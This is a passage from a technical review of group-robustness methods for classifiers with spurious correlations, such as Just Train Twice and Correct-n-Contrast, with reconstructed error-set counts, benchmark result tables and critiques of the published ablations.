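Liu and colleagues report enrichments of 0.32 for non-blond men and 0.01 for non-blond women. These two figures may have been switched, because a model that relied on gender would do worse on the women, as ERM does on the test set (95.1% accuracy, against 99.3% for the men). The minority groups make up about 10% of the error set if the published figures are right and about 24% if they were switched.

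On CivilComments-WILDS, the error set is almost identical to the toxic class. All eight groups of toxic comments have enrichments between 8.48 and 8.58, and none of the non-toxic groups exceeds 0.09. Multiplying these by the overall error rate of 11.3% shows that the first model misclassifies about 96% of the toxic comments that mention an identity and at most 1% of the non-toxic ones. It labels nearly every comment non-toxic, almost regardless of which identity is mentioned.

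Giving these errors more weight is therefore close to giving the rare class more weight, which can be done without a first model. Liu and colleagues note that simple label balancing matches Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on this dataset.

MultiNLI has three classes of equal size, so class rarity can't explain the model's errors. The same multiplication gives an error rate of about 6% for contradictions with a negation and 41% for contradictions without one, as expected if the model relies on negation words. Neutral pairs with a negation have the highest rate, about 67%. But entailments with a negation, the smallest group, have an enrichment of only 1.14, and the model also misclassifies about a third of the neutral pairs without a negation. Many of these pairs are probably difficult for a model with so little training.

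### Which errors matter

The waterbirds on water in the error set help JTT, even though they seem wrongly flagged. When Liu and colleagues removed them, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy was still 86%. JTT's performance seems to depend on how many images the error set contains from each group, and hardly at all on which images they are.

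Another experiment by Liu and colleagues seems to contradict this. They divided the data only by whether the background agrees with the label, and drew random replacements within each part. Replacing the images that disagree lowered worst-group accuracy slightly. Replacing those that agree lowered it a lot, and replacing both kinds gave low worst-group and average accuracy. They took this as a sign that JTT picks out particularly informative examples, but said a change in label balance could also be a cause.

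The reconstructed counts support the second explanation. In the half that agrees, the original error set has 4 landbirds and 136 waterbirds. That half contains 3,498 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds overall, so 140 random replacements would include about 108 landbirds and 32 waterbirds. The swap removes most of the waterbirds on water from the error set, much as the first ablation did. In the half that disagrees, random replacement changes the mix less, from 68 landbirds and 49 waterbirds to about 90 and 27. Both results are compatible with the finding that only the group counts matter.

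Liu and colleagues also tested the error set that a perfect first model would produce. Using the true group labels, they upweighted all the minority examples and no others:

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | All minority examples upweighted | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 57.2% | 81.1% |

The perfect set does much worse than JTT's impure one, probably because it doesn't raise the rare class's share of the training weight. Waterbirds are 23% of both the minority images and the whole training set, so upweighting the minority leaves their share unchanged. On CelebA, 98% of the minority images are non-blond women, so upweighting the minority lowers the share of blond examples from 15% towards 2%. A first model whose predictions matched the spurious attribute more closely could therefore make JTT worse on these datasets.

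Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, argues that recall matters more than precision, because giving extra weight to a majority image does little harm, while a missed minority image gets no extra weight. Kumar flagged 462 Waterbirds training images whose predicted class changed when they were blurred. The flagged set had 70.4% recall for the two minority groups combined and 36.6% precision, compared with about 49% recall and 46% precision for JTT's reconstructed error set.

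Rebalancing the training data with these flags gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 57.3% for ERM and 85.8% with the true groups. This was a single run on one dataset, but it fits the ablations in showing that an error set can contain many majority examples and still be useful, provided their labels are correct.

### Mislabelled examples

A model that has learned a sensible rule will also misclassify an example whose label is wrong. Suppose someone flips 10% of the Waterbirds labels at random, and the first model uses only the background. About 456 majority images now have labels that don't match their background, so they join the error set. About 24 minority images now have labels that do match, so they leave it. The error set then has 216 correctly labelled minority images and 456 mislabelled majority images, so 68% of the examples emphasized in the second training run have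 the wrong label.

Lee and colleagues (2022) ran this experiment with real first models in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, by the share of labels flipped. END is their method.

| | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| Waterbirds, JTT | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
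| Waterbirds, END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| CelebA, ERM | 48.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
| CelebA, JTT | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 15.1 |
| CelebA, END | 82.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 77.8 |

With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, JTT already does worse than ordinary training. At 20%, its average accuracy is 13.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the second model must have learned the labels mostly in reverse.

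Repetition can explain this. If a share η of the majority labels is wrong and each of those images appears λ times, the wrong labels outnumber the right ones once λ exceeds (1 − η)/η. This threshold is nine at 10% noise and four at 20%, and Liu and colleagues set λ to 100 for Waterbirds. Learning from Failure, which also emphasises examples with a high loss, fell from 78.8% to 8.0% on CelebA at 10% noise, but had no such drop on Waterbirds.

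END selects examples by the entropy of the first model's prediction, which is highest when the model divides its probability evenly between the classes. The entropy calculation doesn't use the label, so a wrong label can affect the selection only through training. To limit that effect, Oh and colleagues train the first model with a loss of twice the generalised cross-entropy at q = 1, which gives little influence to examples the model gets badly wrong. They also penalise overconfident predictions and average the model's output over several points in training. On Waterbirds with 30% noise, up to 30% of the selected images were minority images.

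A noise-resistant loss is not enough if the method still selects errors. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, point out that a robust model correctly disagrees with a wrong label, which puts the example in the error set. They studied RAD and SELF, two methods that retrain only a network's final layer. RAD upweights the errors of a strongly regularised linear classifier. SELF, in the version they tested, retrains on the errors with the highest loss, which are the ones most likely to have wrong labels. With 10% label noise on Waterbirds, RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 91.2% to 79.3%, and SELF's fell from 92.8% to 7.6%.

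Their remedy is to correct the labels first, by giving each example the majority label of its nearest neighbours, measured by the network's internal features. With this step, RAD scored 90.7% at 10% noise and 86.9% at 30% noise, compared with 19.5% at 30% noise without it. These experiments used features from a network trained on clean labels. Jo and colleagues report much smaller gains when noise affects the whole training pipeline. They report still worse results when the wrong labels are concentrated in minority groups, where an example's neighbours are more likely to be mislabelled too.

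Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, looked for labelling mistakes already in the data. They removed outliers from the error set before JTT's second training run. They counted an example as an outlier if its internal features were unusually far from the average for its labelled class, measured by the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the class varies in each direction.

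They tested this on MultiNLI and on FEVER, in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They found 24 annotation errors in 100 randomly chosen FEVER outliers, compared with one in 100 other examples. One claim dated a song to 1968 and was labeled "supports", although the evidence gave 1998. For MultiNLI, they found 10 errors in the outliers and 4 in the other examples.

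Removing the outliers, about 2,000 in each dataset, had a modest effect. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from JTT's 75.5% to 77.3%, with no change in the average. On FEVER, the average rose from 86.8% to 87.4%, while worst-group accuracy was practically unchanged (50.5% and 50.2%). Most of the inspected outliers had correct labels, and few or none came from the MultiNLI group that improved, so wrong labels may be only part of the reason for the gain.

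Mistakes in group labels instead mix majority examples into the minority groups. If 5% of examples belong to minority groups and 10% of the attribute annotations are flipped, about two thirds of the examples marked as minority are really majority ones. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) proves for a simplified model that balancing groups with noisy annotations steadily loses its advantage over ordinary training as the noise increases, and is no better once half the annotations are wrong.

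RAD doesn't use group labels in training, so wrong labels don't change its error set. On CelebA, it had overtaken the methods that rely on group labels by the time 10% of the labels were wrong. JTT's error set is also unaffected, but both methods still need correct group labels in the data used to choose their settings.

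## Just Train Twice: retraining with the errors repeated

Just Train Twice gives the error set more influence by copying it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the first model on all the training examples by ordinary training (ERM), and stop after T epochs.
2. Run it on the same examples and collect the ones it misclassifies in the error set E.
3. Build a larger training set with λ copies of each example in E and one copy of every other example.
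4. Train the second model on the larger set, again by ERM, and keep only this model.

The number λ is the upweighting factor. The second run minimises

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(x_i, y_i; \theta), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Including an example 100 times is equivalent to multiplying its loss by 100, because each copy adds that loss to the sum. Liu and colleagues used λ = 100 for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA and 6 for the two text datasets, although the sample MultiNLI command in their published code sets it to 4. JTT with λ = 1 is the same as ERM, so Liu and colleagues expect JTT to do at least as well as ERM if the validation set is large enough to choose λ reliably.

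In its second run, JTT gives each example a fixed weight of 1 or λ. It never runs Group DRO, which keeps changing its weights to emphasize whichever group has the highest loss. Some later papers describe the second run incorrectly. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022), for example, states that Group DRO's performance limits JTT's.

### What the copies do to the training data

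The Waterbirds error set has about 257 images, going by the counts reconstructed from the published enrichments. The first model misclassifies 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, so the larger training set has 4,900 copies of those and one copy of each of the other seven. The same calculation for every group gives:

| Group | Training images | Errors | Entries with λ = 100 | Share before | Share after |
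|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 4,907 | 1% | 16% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 6,916 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,521 | 22% | 48% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,894 | 73% | 13% |
| Total | 4,795 | 257 | 30,238 | 100% | 100% |

In the original data, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 2% of the birds on land. After the copying, the figures are 68% and 56%. The best prediction is now "waterbird" on either background, so a model that uses only the background can't classify more images correctly than one that predicts "waterbird" for every image.

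The same change appears in the loss. Using the background can lower a model's average cross-entropy from 0.54 to 0.17 in the original data, but only from 0.652 to 0.646 in the larger set. Any further reduction there has to come from the bird or from memorising individual photographs.

Getting this far takes a large factor. With λ = 20, the share of waterbirds would be 71% on water and 22% on land, so the background would still be informative. The two shares would be equal at about λ = 176. Above that, the correlation would reverse, because the error set has so few landbirds on land.

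The 257 misclassified images supply 85% of the entries, or about 54 of the 64 in a typical batch. The second model therefore trains on the same few images repeatedly. On Waterbirds it uses the same low learning rate and strong weight decay as the first model, which make those images harder to memorise.

On CelebA, by contrast, the copying does more to reverse the class imbalance than to break the correlation between gender and hair colour. Applying λ = 50 to the published enrichments raises the share of blond people from 15% to about 73%, but gender still predicts hair colour, since about 88% of the women and 29% of the men in the larger set are blond. If Liu and colleagues swapped the two lowest enrichments, as seems possible, the figures are 77% and 48%.

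### Results on the four benchmarks

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with ERM, Learning from Failure, Group DRO and CVaR DRO, a method that concentrates on the examples with the highest current loss. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets. The last column is JTT's gain over ERM as a share of Group DRO's gain.

| | ERM | CVaR DRO | Learning from Failure | JTT | Group DRO | Gap closed by JTT |
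|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 (97.3) | 75.9 (96.0) | 78.0 (91.2) | 86.7 (93.3) | 91.4 (93.5) | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2 (95.6) | 64.4 (82.5) | 77.2 (85.1) | 81.1 (88.0) | 88.9 (92.9) | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 (82.4) | 68.0 (82.0) | 70.2 (80.8) | 72.6 (78.6) | 77.7 (81.4) | 48% |
| CivilComments-WILDS | 57.4 (92.6) | 60.5 (92.5) | 58.8 (92.5) | 69.3 (91.1) | 69.9 (88.9) | 95% |

JTT has the highest worst-group accuracy of the four methods that use no group labels in training. The results in Liu and colleagues' paper show that it closes 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO on average, although the abstract in the conference proceedings gives 85%.

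Some of JTT's leads are small. It beats Learning from Failure by 3.9 points in worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which is about seven photographs if the worst group is the 180 blond men in the test set.

JTT lowers average accuracy by a mean of 4.2 points compared with ERM, ranging from 1.5 points on CivilComments-WILDS to 7.6 on CelebA. On MultiNLI, it gains 4.7 points on the worst group and loses 3.8 on average. Group DRO does better than JTT on both measures on every dataset except CivilComments-WILDS, so group labels are still quite valuable where someone can get them.

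The 95% on CivilComments-WILDS is the highest of the four gap figures but the least impressive, because label balancing alone does about as well as Group DRO there. The Group DRO run on this dataset also lacks an adjustment, used on the other three, that pushes the network to fit small groups more closely.

### A fixed error set and a moving one

CVaR DRO also emphasises difficult examples without group labels, yet it gains much less than JTT. It minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss on the fraction α of the training data with the highest loss:

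$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \max_{q}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i q_i = 1, \;\; 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

The maximum puts the highest allowed weight, 1/(αn), on the αn examples with the highest loss and no weight on the rest. A group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data cannot have a higher average loss than those examples. A low CVaR therefore guarantees a low training loss for every group of that size or larger, even if the groups are unknown.

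In most of these experiments, however, the guarantee did not cover the smallest group. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues tried α = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and 0.2 did best on the validation set, but waterbirds on land make up only 0.012 of the data. On CelebA they also tried 0.00852, the exact share of blond men, and that value did best.

The examples with the highest loss also keep changing as the network learns. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the CVaR set during training, compared with a steady 19% of JTT's error set. At some points the CVaR set included only about 20% of the waterbirds on land. On CelebA, blond men made up a slightly larger share of the CVaR set than of JTT's error set, but the CVaR set was so small that it included 13% of them, compared with nearly 95% for JTT.

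To test whether the changing set was the problem, Liu and colleagues made JTT's error set move as well. They trained the first model for 50 epochs as usual. Then, during the second run, they replaced the error set every K epochs with the second model's own current errors, and tuned all the settings again for each K. The results on Waterbirds, in percent, were:

| Error set | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
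|---|---|---|
| Replaced every 10 epochs | 89.2 | 77.1 |
| Replaced every 20 epochs | 86.3 | 72.1 |
| Replaced every 30 epochs | 91.4 | 86.8 |
| Replaced every 50 epochs | 93.1 | 88.6 |
| Never replaced (standard JTT) | 93.3 | 86.7 |

Liu and colleagues' results support the claim that replacing the error set frequently does harm. However, replacing it every 30 epochs made no difference, and replacing it every 50 epochs was slightly better than never replacing it. Their conclusion that keeping the set fixed appears to be critical is therefore stronger than their results support.

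Just Train Twice leaves open why a fixed error set works better than one updated during training. One plausible explanation is that updating the set removes the extra weight from difficult images too soon. Once the second model classifies a waterbird on land correctly, the image leaves the error set and its weight drops from 100 to 1, so the model can easily get it wrong again. A model that has just trained on a set with 64% waterbirds will also tend to misclassify landbirds, and the next error set will emphasise those. A fixed set keeps the extra weight on the difficult images after the model has learned them.

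### Simple data balancing

Rare classes dominate the error sets of Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments-WILDS, so JTT might be a roundabout way of balancing the classes. Idrissi and colleagues tested this by comparing JTT with two much simpler procedures that don't need a first model. Reweighting samples the training examples so that each class makes up an equal share of each batch on average. Subsampling discards examples from the larger classes until every class is the size of the smallest. Both procedures can also balance groups instead of classes when the training data have group labels.

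These are the worst-group accuracies they found, in percent:

| | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| JTT | No | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | No | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
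| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

In this comparison JTT closes about 9% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO, compared with 75% in the original paper. Its only clear gain is on CivilComments, where class reweighting does equally well. On CelebA it is four points worse than ERM.

The comparison probably understates JTT's performance, though. On the image datasets, Idrissi and colleagues searched ranges that allow 105 combinations of settings for ERM and 1,890 for JTT, which has two extra settings. Their 50 random draws can cover nearly half of ERM's combinations but less than 3% of JTT's. For CelebA, the search selected a learning rate of 0.001 for JTT, a hundred times the rate Liu and colleagues used, and the results varied widely between repeated runs (standard deviation 7.7 points).

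Class reweighting is not clearly better than JTT either. In their significance tests, the methods without group labels were indistinguishable on every dataset, except that class subsampling was worse on CivilComments. They suspect that subsampling discards too many of the few examples in the worst group. The remaining objection to JTT is that it requires training twice and tuning more settings, with no reliable benefit in this study.

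JTT's Waterbirds results are also hard to attribute to breaking the correlation between background and bird type. Balancing the classes leaves the background as informative as before, because it multiplies the odds of a waterbird by the same factor on water and on land. After balancing, 95% of the birds on water and 5% of those on land would be waterbirds, compared with 68% and 56% in JTT's larger set. Yet class balancing and JTT score within a point of each other, and well-tuned ERM does about as well, so a good score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a method has removed the correlation.

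MultiNLI should be more informative, because its three classes are the same size and class balancing changes almost nothing. The 4.7-point gain that Liu and colleagues reported on MultiNLI must therefore have another source, but Idrissi and colleagues found no gain from JTT on that dataset.

On Waterbirds, group subsampling cuts every group to 56 images, so it trains on only 224 of the 4,795 and still reaches 89.1%. Stromberg and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, discarding examples and reweighting them lead to the same optimum. The two can differ when data is limited. If a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression without regularisation converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples nearest to it. Deleting examples can therefore move the boundary, but adding copies of them doesn't.

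*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) analyses such widest-margin classifiers and proves that discarding data to equalise the groups can reduce the worst group's error when the data have heavy tails (frequent extreme values). Deep networks seem to behave similarly. When Idrissi and colleagues looked only at runs with weak regularisation, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for group subsampling and by 9.9 points for JTT. JTT's copies therefore work only if something also keeps the second model from fitting all the training data.

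### More than one spurious attribute

Each of the four benchmarks was built around one kind of spurious attribute, but real photographs can have several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that correcting for one attribute often makes a network rely more on another. They built a dataset called UrbanCars, in which the classifier must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. Each car stands on an urban or country background, with an urban or country object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Background and object each match the car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Neither matches the car in only 20 of the 8,000 images (0.25%).

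Li and colleagues report how far accuracy falls below the average when one or both attributes are misleading. The accuracies below, in percent, are the average minus those gaps. The average weights each group by its frequency in the training data.

| | Average | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| JTT, first model trained for 1 epoch | 95.9 | 87.8 | 82.6 | 55.8 |
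| JTT, first model trained for 2 epochs | 94.6 | 71.3 | 89.3 | 42.5 |
| JTT, first model trained for 60 epochs | 97.2 | 82.1 | 86.5 | 26.7 |

JTT does better than ERM on misleading backgrounds and worse on misleading objects when the first model is trained for one epoch. Training the first model for two epochs reverses both results and lowers JTT's accuracy on misleading backgrounds by 11 points.

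This happens because the network learns the two attributes at different times. Li and colleagues measured how often ERM's predictions matched the background and the object on validation images where neither was correlated with the car. After one epoch, the predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. An early error set therefore consists mainly of images with a misleading background, and a slightly later one has more images with a misleading object. Changing the stopping point by one epoch can therefore switch which attribute JTT corrects for.

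The 60-epoch result is weaker evidence. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) lists a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.0001. A first model trained with those settings has probably fitted nearly all the data by epoch 60, leaving few errors to copy. Liu and colleagues also trained for 60 epochs on Waterbirds, but with a learning rate a hundred times lower and far stronger weight decay.

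The class-balance objection doesn't apply to JTT's gain on UrbanCars, because the dataset already has exactly 4,000 images of each class. JTT nearly doubles accuracy on the images where both attributes mislead, which is better evidence than the Waterbirds score that repeating the errors can weaken a spurious correlation. For the one-epoch run, the supplement gives a slightly better figure than the main paper, equivalent to 58.3% instead of 55.8%.

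Group labels don't prevent the problem if they cover only one attribute. When Li and colleagues gave Group DRO labels for the object but not for the background, the drop in accuracy on misleading backgrounds was 31.4 points, compared with 15.4 under ERM. With both sets of labels it was 10.9. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested JTT on four datasets and found that its performance also depended heavily on which groups the validation labels described.

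Li and colleagues also tried adding a second biased model to Learning from Failure, hoping each biased model would pick up a different attribute, but all three gaps were slightly larger than under ERM. Their proposed method instead trains a separate final layer for each known type of attribute, on images edited to change that attribute. It reduced the gap for images where both attributes are misleading from 69.2 points to 5.9, but it requires knowing the attributes in advance and being able to edit them.

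### When correcting one attribute hurts

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a linear model in which each feature adds to or subtracts from the correct class's score. Suppose the car is worth 1 point, the background 3 and the object 2, and a feature subtracts its points when it is misleading. The prediction is correct if the total is positive.

| | Using both attributes | After removing the background |
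|---|---|---|
| Misleading object only | 1 + 3 − 2 = 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Both misleading | 1 − 3 − 2 = −4 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

The classifier used to get images with a misleading object right because the background outweighed the object. Without the background, it gets them wrong. The worst total still rises from −4 to −1, and removing the object as well would leave a total of 1 for every image. Alavi proves that, in the model generally, removing a spurious attribute never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can hurt individual groups.

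This partly answers Li and colleagues, and their own results are consistent with it. Both early-stopped versions of JTT do worse than ERM on one kind of image but better on the images where ERM is worst. Alavi repeated the UrbanCars experiment and found the same pattern. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 20.0% for ERM, but the gap for misleading objects widened to 16.4 points.

However, the proof doesn't cover JTT, because it assumes that edits to the training images make an attribute completely random, while JTT only changes how often each image appears. In Alavi's simulations, when only half of the training examples were edited, the model still relied on the attribute somewhat, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. A guarantee about the worst group also offers limited reassurance to someone who cares about a particular group.

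JTT did much worse in Alavi's other experiments, which used the same optimiser for every method and always kept the model from the last epoch. On CelebA it reached 49.8%, compared with 44.8% for ERM and the 81.1% reported for JTT in the original paper. On the harder of two versions of Spawrious, an image dataset with misleading backgrounds, JTT scored 26.6% and ERM scored 34.1%.

In the most extreme test, Alavi added four spurious attributes to photographs of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95% of the time. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 0.2%, and even Group DRO reached only 34.4%. Among 8,000 training images, the expected number with all four attributes mismatched to the label is 0.05, so JTT almost certainly had no such image to repeat.

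## Correct-n-Contrast: retraining by comparing pairs of examples

JTT's second run changes how often the network trains on each image, but the network still learns from each image separately. Correct-n-Contrast (CnC) adds a loss that compares images in pairs. The loss is low when the network produces similar representations for two waterbirds on different backgrounds, and different representations for a waterbird and a landbird on the same background.

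### Contrastive learning

In an image classifier such as ResNet-50, an encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation (2,048 numbers in ResNet-50), and a final linear layer turns the representation into a score for each class. Ordinary training shapes the representation only through those scores, while contrastive learning shapes it directly by making some pairs of representations more similar and others less similar.

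Each comparison starts from one example, the anchor. A positive is an example whose representation should be close to the anchor's, and a negative is one whose representation should be far from the anchor's. The original form of the method uses no class labels, so the positive is usually another crop of the same photograph and the negatives are other photographs. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) uses class labels to choose them. Every other example in the batch is a positive if it belongs to the anchor's class and a negative if it doesn't.

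The method scales each representation z to length 1, so the dot product of two representations runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical) and measures their similarity. For an anchor z with M positives and N negatives, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \frac{\exp(z^\top z_m^+/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M}\exp(z^\top z_k^+/\tau) + \sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp(z^\top z_n^-/\tau)}$$

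The temperature τ is a small constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose that M = N, that every positive has similarity s⁺ to the anchor, and that every negative has similarity s⁻. The formula then reduces to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \log M + \log\!\left(1 + e^{(s^- - s^+)/\tau}\right)$$

On Waterbirds, CnC uses 17 positives, 17 negatives and τ = 0.1. If a network relies on the background, the similarity might be 0.3 for the positives and 0.6 for the negatives, which gives a loss of 5.88. If training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to 2.83, almost exactly its minimum of log 17. In this example the loss depends only on the difference between the two similarities, and once the positives are ahead by several times τ, widening the difference barely reduces the loss.

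Khosla and colleagues showed that difficult pairs (a positive far from the anchor, or a negative close to it) also contribute much more to the gradient than pairs the network already places well.

Without negatives, the encoder could minimize the loss by giving every image the same representation. Wang and Isola (2020) proved in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* that with a very large number of random negatives, the loss splits into an alignment term and a uniformity term. The alignment term is smallest when positive pairs have the same representation, and the uniformity term is smallest when representations spread evenly over all directions. Giving every image the same representation therefore minimizes the alignment term but maximizes the uniformity term.

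### Choosing the pairs

Supervised contrastive learning does not by itself stop a network from relying on spurious correlations. On Waterbirds, the background matches in about 90% of random same-class pairs and differs in about 90% of random different-class pairs. A network can therefore get most comparisons right by grouping images by background.

CnC selects the other pairs, using the first model's predictions in place of background labels:

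| | Same first-model prediction as the anchor | Different first-model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Same class as the anchor** | Not used | Positive |
| **Different class** | Negative | Not used |

If the first model predicts purely from the background, each positive shows the same kind of bird as the anchor on the other background, and each negative shows the other kind of bird on the same background. Matching images by background is then wrong in every comparison, so the network can lower the loss only by using the bird. These difficult pairs also produce large gradients.

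On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues use 17 positives and 17 negatives per anchor. Suppose the anchor is a landbird on land, and the first model's predictions match the backgrounds exactly. A batch then contains:

1. the anchor and 16 more landbirds on land;
2. 17 landbirds on water, the anchor's positives;
3. 17 waterbirds on land, the anchor's negatives;
4. 17 waterbirds on water.

The batch includes waterbirds on water because CnC uses each batch twice. After comparing the anchor with its positives and negatives, it makes the first landbird on water a second anchor. This image's positives are the 17 landbirds on land, and its negatives are the 17 waterbirds on water. The batch of 68 images gives 68 comparisons, 34 for each anchor. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix gives the positives the same condition as the negatives. This looks like a misprint, since the main algorithm has the rule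 in the table.

The four groups are the same size in this batch, although waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training data. The way CnC chooses pairs therefore also balances the groups, to the extent that the first model's predictions match the backgrounds.

### Combining the two losses

The contrastive loss trains only the encoder, so CnC also needs a loss for the final layer. It adds the ordinary cross-entropy, averaged over the images in the batch:

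$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}}$$

The contrastive weight w is 0.75 on all four benchmarks. The contrastive term is the sum over the two anchors. On Waterbirds, the second model starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trains for five epochs, updating its weights after every 32 batches.

Because the batches are balanced, training with the cross-entropy term alone would resemble the group reweighting that Idrissi and colleagues tested, but with predicted groups instead of true ones. Zhang and colleagues did not report a run with that term alone. In their closest test, they varied w on Colored MNIST, and worst-group accuracy was 70.4% at w = 0.2, 74.2% at 0.4, 75.3% at 0.6, 77.4% at 0.8 and 75.8% at 0.9. The contrastive loss seems to add several points on that dataset, though each figure has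 a standard deviation of one to three points.

The way batches are built made a large difference to another method, Predictive Group Invariance (PGI). PGI also infers groups from a first model, then penalises differences between the class probabilities that the second model gives to inferred groups of the same class. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 51.0% with ordinary random batches and 79.5% when Zhang and colleagues built the batches as CnC does.

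They also tested three changes to the design on Waterbirds:

| | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CnC | 88.5% | 90.9% |
| One anchor per batch | 85.2% | 90.1% |
| Encoder first, final layer afterwards | 84.0% | 87.7% |
| Contrastive loss on a projection of the representation | 82.4% | 88.7% |

The projection is a small network that most contrastive methods place after the encoder and discard once training ends. It lets the encoder keep information that the contrastive loss would otherwise remove, such as an object's colour. That is a disadvantage for CnC, which is meant to remove information such as the background. When training was split into two steps and the encoder stayed trainable in the second, ordinary cross-entropy training undid the contrastive training and brought back a gap similar to ERM's.

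### Clusters in place of predictions

The sampling rule needs a guess at each image's spurious attribute. The first model's predicted class can serve as that guess, but for all the benchmark results Zhang and colleagues clustered the first model's representations instead. They compressed the representations to two dimensions with UMAP, a technique designed to keep neighbouring points together, and divided them into as many clusters as there are classes. They then gave each cluster a class name, choosing the assignment that agreed best with the training labels, and used that name as the "prediction" for every image in the cluster.

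The idea comes from Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, whose method, GEORGE, clusters each class separately and runs Group DRO on the clusters. They argue that hidden groups should show up in the representations because the final layer's only input is the representation. If two groups of the same class had identically distributed representations, the model would have the same error rate on both. A group with a higher error rate must therefore have differently distributed representations, and a larger difference in accuracy requires a clearer separation. Standard clustering still often failed to find small clusters, even when they were well separated, so Sohoni and colleagues first looked for more clusters than they expected and then discarded the spurious ones.

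Clusters can follow the spurious attribute even when the predicted classes do not. Zhang and colleagues report that their first model's output matched gender for 84.0% of CelebA images. The true hair colour matches the gender stereotype in only 55% of the training images, so the predictions of a model that is 95.7% accurate on hair colour, as Sagawa and colleagues found with strong weight decay, could match gender in at most about 59%. The 84.0% must therefore describe the clusters, unless this first model was far less accurate. Such clusters would let CnC pair blond men with blond women, whereas JTT's error set on CelebA consists mostly of blond women.

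The corresponding figure for Waterbirds, 94.7%, is less informative because the bird's label matches the background 95% of the time. A useless first model that had memorised every label would therefore score slightly higher. A plot of the Waterbirds representations is better evidence. Its clusters match the backgrounds more closely than the predicted classes do, although Zhang and colleagues call this result preliminary.

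A simplified model shows how strong the spurious feature has to be. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, give the core feature a strength of 1 and the spurious feature a strength of B, and let the two agree with probability ρ. The centres of the two classes are then at ((2ρ − 1)B, 1) and at the opposite point. A minority example of the first class is at (−B, 1), apart from noise, and it is closer to the wrong centre when

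$$(2\rho - 1)\,B^2 > 1$$

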